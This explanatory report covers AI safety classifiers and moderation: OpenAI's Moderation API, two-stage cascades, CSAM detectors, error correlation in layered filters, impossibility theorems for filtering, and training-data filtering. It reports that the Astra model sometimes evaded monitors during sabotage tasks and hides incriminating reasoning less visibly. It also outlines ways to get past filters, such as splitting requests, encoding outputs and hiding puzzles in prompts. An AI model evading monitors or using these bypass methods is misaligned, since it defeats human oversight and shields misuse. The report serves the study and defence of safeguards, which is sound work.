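The classifier now has 13 categories, including two for advice on illegal acts. It gives each category a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no result. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which isn't. Developers can set their own thresholds on the scores, but OpenAI warns that these may need adjusting as it continues to upgrade the classifier.

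Seven of the categories, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. They return a score of 0 for an image submitted without text. A developer could easily mistake that score for a clean result, even though the classifier hasn't checked the image for those harms.

If the application streams an answer, the moderation scores arrive only when the answer is complete, and the user may already have read it. For models that use tools, the classifier checks what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but not the tool's name or description. When moderation fails, the application gets an error instead of scores. Most of OpenAI's sample programs then fail closed by stopping, but developers can program their applications to continue.

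In ChatGPT, OpenAI makes these decisions itself. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, an internal version of the Moderation API checks prompts, completions and uploads. When it detects a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and may prevent the user from sharing the chat. OpenAI bans accounts only in very limited cases. It does not explain there how the internal version differs from the public one.

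### A biology question in two stages

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks why some strains of bird flu spread between mammals and others don't. The user could be a student, a worried farmer or, very rarely, someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. A useful answer and a dangerous one would use many of the same words, so a small classifier may not reliably tell them apart.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company checks biology and self-harm content in two stages. First, a small, fast classifier, similar to those in the Moderation API, flags content on the subject. OpenAI tunes it for high recall, and it only has to recognise biology, harmful or not, so it should flag even a schoolchild's question about bird flu. As in other cascades, the flag only sends the content on for a closer check.

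Safety Reasoner does the closer check. It is a reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it gives a result. It compares the chatbot's output with a detailed taxonomy, and the result determines how the system responds. An explanation of how flu viruses attach to cells in the airways would presumably be acceptable, while laboratory instructions for altering a virus would not. OpenAI doesn't include its biology taxonomy in the post, so readers can only guess exactly where the line falls between these two answers. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the fast classifier checks the question, the answer or both.

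OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its results matched the judgements of human experts on how a policy applied. Unlike an ordinary classifier, Safety Reasoner receives the written policy along with the content. An ordinary classifier has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing them means retraining it. With Safety Reasoner, if OpenAI decides that a certain kind of question about flu is harmless after all, it can edit the policy.

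When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and uses a lot of compute to apply them carefully, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute, though OpenAI gives no average.

Safety Reasoner also adds delay, which OpenAI avoids in some circumstances by running it asynchronously. For images and for Sora 2, its video generator, OpenAI evaluates output step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time.

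OpenAI calls the fast classifier "high-recall", but its post gives no recall figure for either that classifier or Safety Reasoner. Both figures matter in judging the design. If the fast classifier forwarded 95% of dangerous answers to Safety Reasoner, and Safety Reasoner recognised 90% of those, the two stages together would catch 85.5%.

### The public version of Safety Reasoner

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that work in a similar way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Anyone can download, modify and use them. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model classifies the content and gives its reasoning. The policy needn't concern safety in the usual sense. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*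 (2025), the models handle only text, and the company recommends using them to label content, not to chat with users.

The visible reasoning helps a developer work out whether a bad result came from the model or from a badly written policy. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better than a model working from a written policy, and it suggests that developers with more complex risks may want to train such a classifier.

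Developers outside OpenAI can now build a system like its two-stage one. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* describes a child-safety event where OpenAI helped engineers from several companies combine the Moderation API with gpt-oss-safeguard to detect grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse the child.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Computer security poses the same difficulty as biology, since people who fix software flaws and people who exploit them ask similar questions. OpenAI combines refusal training, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious activity, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). For GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, it added activation classifiers, or probes, to detect cyber abuse. It also improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that work on many different requests. The post gives no separate results for the probes,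 so readers can't tell from it how much they contributed.

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 with stronger safeguards, because the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, which include cybersecurity, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models, and it expected those earlier models to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which makes it somewhat less likely that Astra had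 just learned the attacker's patterns. These tests also leave out the production classifiers, so they measure only the model's own behavior.

OpenAI now varies its safeguards by user. For accounts it considers higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and monitoring covers more context. This could help against an attacker who spreads a project over several innocent-looking conversations. It could also make Astra less useful to a security researcher whose legitimate work looks suspicious.

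Other classifiers deal with harm that no user asked for. They check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, such as bypassing a security restriction to finish a task, and can stop the work automatically. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all of Astra's tool use outside the company, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

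These monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating there. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also warned users before the release that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work not obviously related to computer security.

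### Known and new images of child abuse

OpenAI doesn't rely on its general Moderation API to detect child abuse images. The API's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the API.

In 2025, OpenAI described two methods for checking ChatGPT uploads. It found known images by matching hashes against fingerprints from its own child-safety team and from a library kept by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. For images not yet catalogued, it used a classifier made by Thorn. Staff reviewed content only when a classifier flagged possible abuse. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* presents both kinds of tool to other developers.

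Uploaded images need checking even when the user isn't asking for a new one. OpenAI found that some people uploaded abuse images and asked for detailed written descriptions of them, or used them in sexual role-play. If the service detects such an image, it can stop the model from complying.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier of its own, which it announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It gives images a risk score, so that reviewers can start with the most urgent, and has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. Approved organisations can use it free of charge. As ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains, they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. (ROOST makes a free tool for doing this and worked with OpenAI on the launch.)

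Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the new classifier could reduce the number of images that need review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as the existing system. OpenAI also found that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is the same result expressed differently. If the old system flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10% to 19%.

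This helps reviewers, because they look at fewer harmless images for each abusive one they find. The 48% doesn't measure how many abusive images both systems missed. In the example, it would be the same whether the uploads contained 110 such images or 300.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from three companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These percentages aren't comparable, because the fal figure is the precision of high-confidence flags, the SafetyKit figure is recall for one kind of image, and the invideo AI ban rate also depends on that company's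 rules.

More unusually, OpenAI (2026) published the classifier's model card, a document that sets out a model's data, performance and limitations. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that companies widely used such classifiers with little documentation of how they work or where they fail. Three of them were among those who welcomed OpenAI's card in November.

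*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) also highlights the card's most troubling result. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the share it missed for other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish model cards.

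Better testing is difficult because, as OpenAI notes, US law prohibits testing AI models with CSAM, even simulated material. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier through a partnership with NCMEC, using restricted data from past cases.

In the same month, OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT for people who ask for abuse material. The system stops the conversation, explains the harm and directs the user to specialist help. Kumari and Newsroom America report that it also pauses access for 24 hours. But Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, based on OpenAI's help pages, reports that OpenAI suspends accounts only in some cases and hasn't specified a standard length. The warnings apply to personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not yet to business or education workspaces, voice mode, Codex or the desktop apps.

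### What OpenAI does not publish

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and human review among its methods and explains how users can appeal. It does not give the methods' thresholds or error rates, or the number of prompts and answers they stop, so users can't tell how often requests are wrongly blocked.

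The developer guide to the Moderation API defines every category but gives no recall or false positive rate. Markov and colleagues published accuracy scores on public data in 2022, and OpenAI released a set of labelled public texts. For privacy and legal reasons, OpenAI withheld the test set drawn from real traffic. Outsiders can therefore measure the classifier's accuracy on text such as Reddit comments, but not on the long prompts OpenAI built it for.

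OpenAI publishes the number of reports it makes to NCMEC. In its notes on the figures for the first half of 2025, it warns that several reports may concern the same user or the same content. A rise in reports could also result from more abuse, more users or better detection, and the counts don't measure how much abuse OpenAI missed.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing exact thresholds would help attackers adjust prompts to stay just below them. Publishing recall for each category would help attackers much less, and developers could use it to see which harms they need to check for in some other way. For its image classifier, OpenAI has published detailed precision and recall figures on the most sensitive material it handles, so it could presumably do the same for hate or self-harm.

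## What theory says about combining classifiers

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI publishes error rates for most of its text filters, so this example uses invented rates to show how errors combine. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and checks them with a classifier that has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The classifier catches 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 flags are correct.

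### The base rate

The share of harmful requests in the traffic is called the base rate. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

In the example, $b$ is 0.001. Perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags from 8.7% to only 9.1%, because it adds 50 correct flags to nearly 10,000 wrong ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

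Axelsson made this point about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits the performance of such software. Break-ins can be much rarer than harmful prompts. Course slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) use an example with a million log records a day and one or two intrusions, each leaving ten records. With the classifier above, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be correct.

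*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma facing whoever responds to a detector's alarms. Acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper analyses policies that involve waiting before responding. A chatbot provider can similarly watch an account after one flag and act only after several.

### Letting either classifier block, or requiring both

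If we add a second classifier with the same error rates, and the two make their mistakes independently, the second is equally likely to miss a harmful request whether or not the first missed it.

If either classifier can block a request, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so on average 2.5 of the 1,000 harmful requests get through. But harmless requests must also pass both classifiers, and the service wrongly blocks about 19,880 of them. Adding the second classifier stops 47.5 more harmful requests on average and blocks about 9,890 more harmless ones, or about 208 for each extra harmful request stopped.

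In a cascade, the service blocks a request only if both classifiers flag it. This catches 0.95 × 0.95 of the harmful requests, about 902, and wrongly blocks about 100 harmless ones, so nine in ten blocks are now correct. The second classifier processes only 10,940 requests instead of a million. But the service misses about 98 harmful requests, almost twice as many as with one classifier.

Operators can catch some of those missed requests by lowering the first stage's threshold. If that stage flagged 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, the cascade would catch about 940 harmful requests and block about 1,000 harmless ones.

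The benefit of adding layers depends on how independent their failures are. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still 10%, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

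### How much overlap costs

Real classifiers probably fall somewhere between those extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for the chance that a harmful request gets past two safeguards that read the same input:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. When both miss rates are 5%, the formula reduces to $0.0025 + 0.0475\rho$. Replacing the miss rates with false positive rates gives the chance that both classifiers wrongly flag a harmless request. The table applies the formula to the example.

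| Correlation | Either can block: harmful requests let through | Either can block: harmless requests blocked | Both must agree: harmful requests caught | Both must agree: harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 19,880 | 902 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 18,891 | 907 | 1,089 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 14,935 | 926 | 5,045 |
| 1 | 50 | 9,990 | 950 | 9,990 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the classifiers' errors almost triples the number of harmful requests that get past both. When both must agree to block a request, the same correlation multiplies the number of wrongly blocked requests by eleven. The two classifiers therefore need to miss different harmful requests if either can block, and to raise different false alarms if both must agree. The table uses one correlation for both kinds of error, but in a real pair one kind could be correlated and the other not.

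Even when two classifiers' misses overlap, the second helps if it blocks anything that the first lets through, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note. At a correlation of 0.5, it stops 24 of the 50 harmful requests that the first would miss. But overlap affects which classifier is worth adding. One with only 80% recall but fully independent misses would leave 10 of those requests, while one with 95% recall and a correlation of 0.5 would leave 26. Dung and Mai similarly argue that in safety research, a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances.

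### Why independence is the assumption to doubt

Two classifiers that have nothing in common can still make the same errors, because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests are blunt, and each classifier misses 1% of them. The other 100 are subtle, and each classifier misses 41%. Each still misses 50 in total. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, about 17 requests get past both, almost all of them subtle. That is nearly seven times the 2.5 expected from multiplying their overall miss rates of 5%.

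Shared training data also makes classifiers' errors overlap. If two developers use the same public dataset, both classifiers will tend to be weak on whatever it lacks. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guard models (language models trained as safety classifiers), found large differences between categories and suggests that developers have underrepresented some risks. In its Instagram section, the average F1 score across guard models was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. These averages don't show that the models missed the same items, but adding a second model that is also bad at detecting identity misrepresentation can't help much in that category.

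Putting classifiers at different points may not help either. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, on models' written reasoning and on final answers. At all three points, the same family of disguised prompts reduced their performance more than any other.

Errors from shared labels are harder to detect. If annotators marked some kind of dangerous request as harmless, every classifier trained on their labels will tend to let it through. In a test set with the same labels, these misses will count as correct decisions, so they won't show up in the recall figures or the measured correlation.

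General-purpose language models, which can also work as classifiers, make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models were too often wrong on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by models from three developers and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

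None of these three studies tested safety classifiers, and some of their measures don't work for them. When two models choose the same wrong answer out of four, it suggests that their errors are related. But two yes-or-no classifiers that are both wrong always give the same answer, so their agreement adds no information. The useful figure for moderation is how often both classifiers are wrong about the same item.

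Attackers are the strongest reason to doubt that combined classifiers will perform as well as their measured recall suggests. A recall of 95% is measured on a fixed set of harmful requests, but an attacker can keep changing a request until it passes. An attacker who faces two classifiers will look for wording that both miss.

### What it means for safeguards to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with automated attacks on seven safeguards placed around two small open models from 2023. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes and simpler filters that look for unusual text. They also distinguish three questions that researchers tend to confuse. The first is whether an attacker can achieve the same harmful goals against each of two safeguards, using a different prompt for each. The second is whether one prompt gets past both, which is what the formula describes. The third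 is how often an attacker gets past the whole system.

A filter and a guard model can each fail when attacked alone but still stop attacks when used together. One wording may get past the filter and another may get past the guard model, while no single wording gets past both.

When the researchers attacked the safeguards separately on Vicuna, the weaker of the two models, the results for pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Much of this overlap seems to have come from the model, which was easier to push into some harmful tasks than others, rather than from a weakness the safeguards shared. Even with no safeguards, two runs of the same attack on the model had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how difficult each task was removed 71% of the association on Vicuna and 34% on the other model, Llama 2.

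One of the filters and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.000 on shared prompts only because neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts. A correlation between classifiers therefore means little unless researchers also report how much each one blocks.

Estimates made by combining the safeguards' separate results were too optimistic about the assembled system. Without the guard model, attacks on the six remaining safeguards were predicted to succeed 47% of the time but actually succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Adding the guard model reduced the success rate to 2%, but the guard model alone had already achieved 3%, so it provided nearly all the protection. A second kind of attack got past the guard model more often, 19% of the time.

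The researchers also gave the system 100 harmless prompts. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 different prompts in total. If they had refused prompts independently of one another, the total would have been 81, so they were wrong about many of the same prompts. In this case the overlap helps users, because fewer harmless prompts are refused. But the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affected how the model and the other safeguards responded. The formula applies only to classifiers that read the same text and leave it unchanged.

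### Whether any filter can judge every text

More varied classifiers would reduce the overlap, but some researchers have asked whether even an ideal filter could catch everything. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that classify text by its meaning, as most safety classifiers are supposed to do.

Their first argument concerns computer programs, which language models can read and write. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. If some programs' behaviour has a property, such as doing damage, and others' lacks it, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has that property. This is because a program can do a calculation and cause damage only if the calculation finishes. To judge the program, a filter would have to know whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure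 can determine this in every case.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and prompt length. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. The researchers cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too, but antivirus software also shows that an imperfect detector can be worth having.

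Their second argument does hold for texts of limited length. It concerns a filter that reads only the model's output, and it assumes the following:

- The model can apply any reversible rewriting that the user requests.
- The filter doesn't know which rewritings the user can reverse.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden after rewriting if the user can recover the original.

The researchers conclude that such a filter must permit either every output or none. If it permitted some texts and forbade others, one could pair an equal number of each so that every permitted text stands for a forbidden one. The user might know this code, so a permitted soup recipe could be a forbidden text in disguise. The filter would then have to forbid the recipe too, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted.

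The argument is weakest where it moves from "this could be a coded message" to "this must be forbidden". A practical filter can allow soup recipes because almost none of them are coded messages. To write a codebook that pairs a recipe with a particular forbidden text, an attacker would already need to have that text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a rewriting method that works on text the attacker hasn't seen, and that models may make mistakes in applying it. Their proof also doesn't cover exchange classifiers, which can read the user's instructions along with the answer.

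Their third argument does apply to exchange classifiers. A user can split a harmful request into harmless parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. Even a very accurate filter can't detect this if it judges one conversation at a time. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so this method is less useful to a beginner.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating moderation as a computer security problem, with user monitoring and controls on what untrusted inputs can do. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Position* (2024), describes the results as limits on verifying what outputs mean and on identifying threats assembled from parts. That description fits their arguments better than the claim that filtering is impossible.

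### Filters that are weaker than the model

Safety classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference in computing power can itself let harmful prompts get past the classifier.

Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model. The filter's developers can send test prompts to the model while training the filter, but the filter lacks full access to the model's internals. Innocent prompts are highly varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

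In the puzzle used for the proof, the solver has to find $r^{2^t} \bmod n$. This means starting with $r$, squaring it $t$ times and keeping the remainder after division by $n$, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to find the answer faster. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

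Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model, and a way to generate harmful prompts for it, such that no filter of this kind can reliably distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones. Writing any prompt involves many arbitrary choices, and the proof uses these choices to encode a hidden puzzle that contains a harmful request. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter doesn't. If a fast filter could recognise such prompts, people could use it to learn something about the puzzle's solution quickly, which one of the assumptions rules out.

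The theorem proves that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that any current chatbot is one. The researchers designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore stronger than the theorem. Ball and colleagues reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

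Two further theorems cover much more powerful prompt filters, but they assume that the model uses a secret key to help the attacker. That could happen if someone had sabotaged the model, but it doesn't describe ordinary misuse well.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, including filters that read the prompt and have more computing power than the model. Here they define harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle that would take far too long. The result has little bearing on insults or sexual images, which people can recognise at once. It is more relevant to harm that appears only later, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

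### What the theorems leave open

A probe falls outside these assumptions because it reads the model's activations, so it can use computation the model has already done. If the model has worked out a hidden request, its activations may contain some trace of that request, but a small probe may not recognise it. One of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the prompts from their main attack. A probe also adds most when its mistakes differ from those of text-only classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues measured this for Anthropic's system.

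An output filter may also catch what a prompt filter misses. In the main construction by Ball and colleagues, the model answers the hidden request openly, so an output filter could recognise the answer if its harm is easy to see. To evade both filters, an attacker would have to disguise the answer as well as the request.

The more general reply is that these are worst-case theorems. They establish that a way past the filter exists, but not how much time or skill it takes to find one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past one classifier, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average, or 400 against two classifiers with independent errors. If the service closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of success before then is about 23% with one classifier and 1.2% with two. If the two classifiers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, that chance is about 12%. Glukhov and colleagues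 doubt that better detection can offer guarantees, but they agree that it can make evasion harder.

In some ways, the defender's position is worse than this calculation suggests. Attackers learn from failed attempts and can open new accounts. They can also share a method that works, so only the first person has to do all the work of finding it. For a harm where one success could be catastrophic, raising the average effort an attack takes may not be enough.

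The best single test of whether the theorems limit filters in practice would be to measure how long skilled people need to get past a complete system, and to repeat the measurement as its filters improve. If better filters keep adding many hours, developers still have room to improve them, whatever the worst case may be. If the time hardly changes, the cause may be a more basic limit.

Researchers could then look for the cause by running successful attacks against filters of different sizes. If the cause is too little computing power, as in the theorem by Ball and colleagues, small filters should keep missing the attacks even after retraining, while filters closer to the model's size should catch them. If a small filter learns to catch new attacks of the same kind from a few examples, the cause was more likely a gap in its training data.

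The argument by Glukhov and colleagues about rewritten outputs depends on how well models follow complicated instructions. Testers could turn the filters off and compare a model's answers to disguised requests with its answers to the same requests in plain language. If the disguised requests get much less useful answers, attackers gain less even when they evade the filters. Testers would need to repeat the comparison for each new model, because disguise may do less harm to a more capable model's answers.

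## Experiments on filtering training data

Filters on prompts and outputs don't remove any harmful information the model has learned, so a single disguised request that gets past them can be enough to obtain it. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning that information. If this works, someone who gets past every other layer still gets nothing useful.

To test data filtering, researchers score each document or image in a training set with a classifier and remove everything above a threshold, or give it less weight. They then train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, and compare the two. Without the second model, they couldn't tell whether poor answers about a filtered topic, such as viruses, came from the filter or from a model that was weak at everything. The comparison is expensive because each new version of the filter requires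 training another model from scratch. The computing contract for the training runs described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cost $476,000.

### Violent and sexual images in DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, about the company's image generator, is an early public account of such a comparison. OpenAI built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content, starting with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each, and ran them on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It chose thresholds that favoured recall, because making the model forget something would be much harder than teaching it more later. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which didn't break the company's content policy.

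To check the effect, the company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it, but it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model made more pictures of men than of women, while almost all of the filtered model's pictures showed men.

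The likely cause was visible in the captions, where filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased.

The company corrected the imbalance by reweighting the images that remained. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave the image this weight in training:

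$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so it counts as much as four images with a weight of 1. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would find broad kinds of image that the filter had made scarcer, because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. But reweighting can't restore deleted images, so the model still learned from a narrower selection of images of women.

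For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. This left more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images from the DALL·E 2 data, because earlier models sometimes reproduced training pictures, which raises copyright and privacy questions. A few hundred of 50,000 prompts from the training captions had produced copies. Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. The retrained model reproduced no training images for any of the prompts, and human evaluators slightly preferred its pictures.

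### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web, and parts of it went into training the Stable Diffusion image generators. LAION, the German non-profit that assembled it, had filtered it for child sexual abuse material before release. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked it again by matching hashes, running classifiers and looking for images similar to known abuse images. He found many hundreds of known abuse images, as well as new ones that outside organisations verified.

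LAION withdrew the dataset and compared it with about 16 million fingerprints of known material from two child-protection organisations, plus others from Thiel. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matches, including 1,008 links that Thiel had found to be still working. Many of the other links were probably dead, so LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound. The bound applies only to material these organisations had already catalogued. The fingerprints matched only identical files, so a resized copy of a known image could go undetected.

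About four in every ten million links were matches, so a random sample of the size set in China's standard would almost certainly have missed them all.

Most of the matched images had received very high scores from a classifier for unsafe images, mainly above 0.99, but so had a huge number of other images. In its cleaned version of the dataset, LAION removed every image that scored above 0.95 and also triggered a keyword filter. This removed about 65 million images, or roughly 29,000 for each suspected link. A developer might accept losing 1.1% of the dataset, but human reviewers could not check 65 million images to find two thousand. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough for this purpose and advises anyone building a dataset from the web to get fingerprint lists from expert organisations.

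It is unclear how much of this material reached the models. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would have abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training on it, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

### Removing expert knowledge from language models

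For language models, research on filtering training data focuses mostly on knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Researchers usually measure this knowledge with harmless proxies, such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert subjects close to weapons development. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtered out text related to biological threats. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology.

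| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters |
| Data removed | 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training, 9.4% in the final phase | Not given | 3% to 50% of tokens, depending on the threshold |
| Effect on target knowledge | Multiple choice: 43.0% to 35.4%. Without seeing the options: 36.3% to 24.4% | Multiple choice: 33.7% to 30.8% | About chance on two medical exams |
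| Effect on general ability | Average of four tests: 56.1% to 55.5% | No significant drop | Slight loss in biology, none in other subjects |
| Later fine-tuning | Resistant for up to 10,000 steps | Not tested | Up to 13 times as much text needed as for a model treated after training |

The figures for O'Brien and colleagues come from their stricter filter, a blocklist. They used a language model to extract 6,178 specialist terms from papers on the target subject, then removed every document that contained two or more of them. On a labelled test set, the filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Relevant documents are scarcer on the web than in that test set, so more than half of what the filter deleted was probably harmless.

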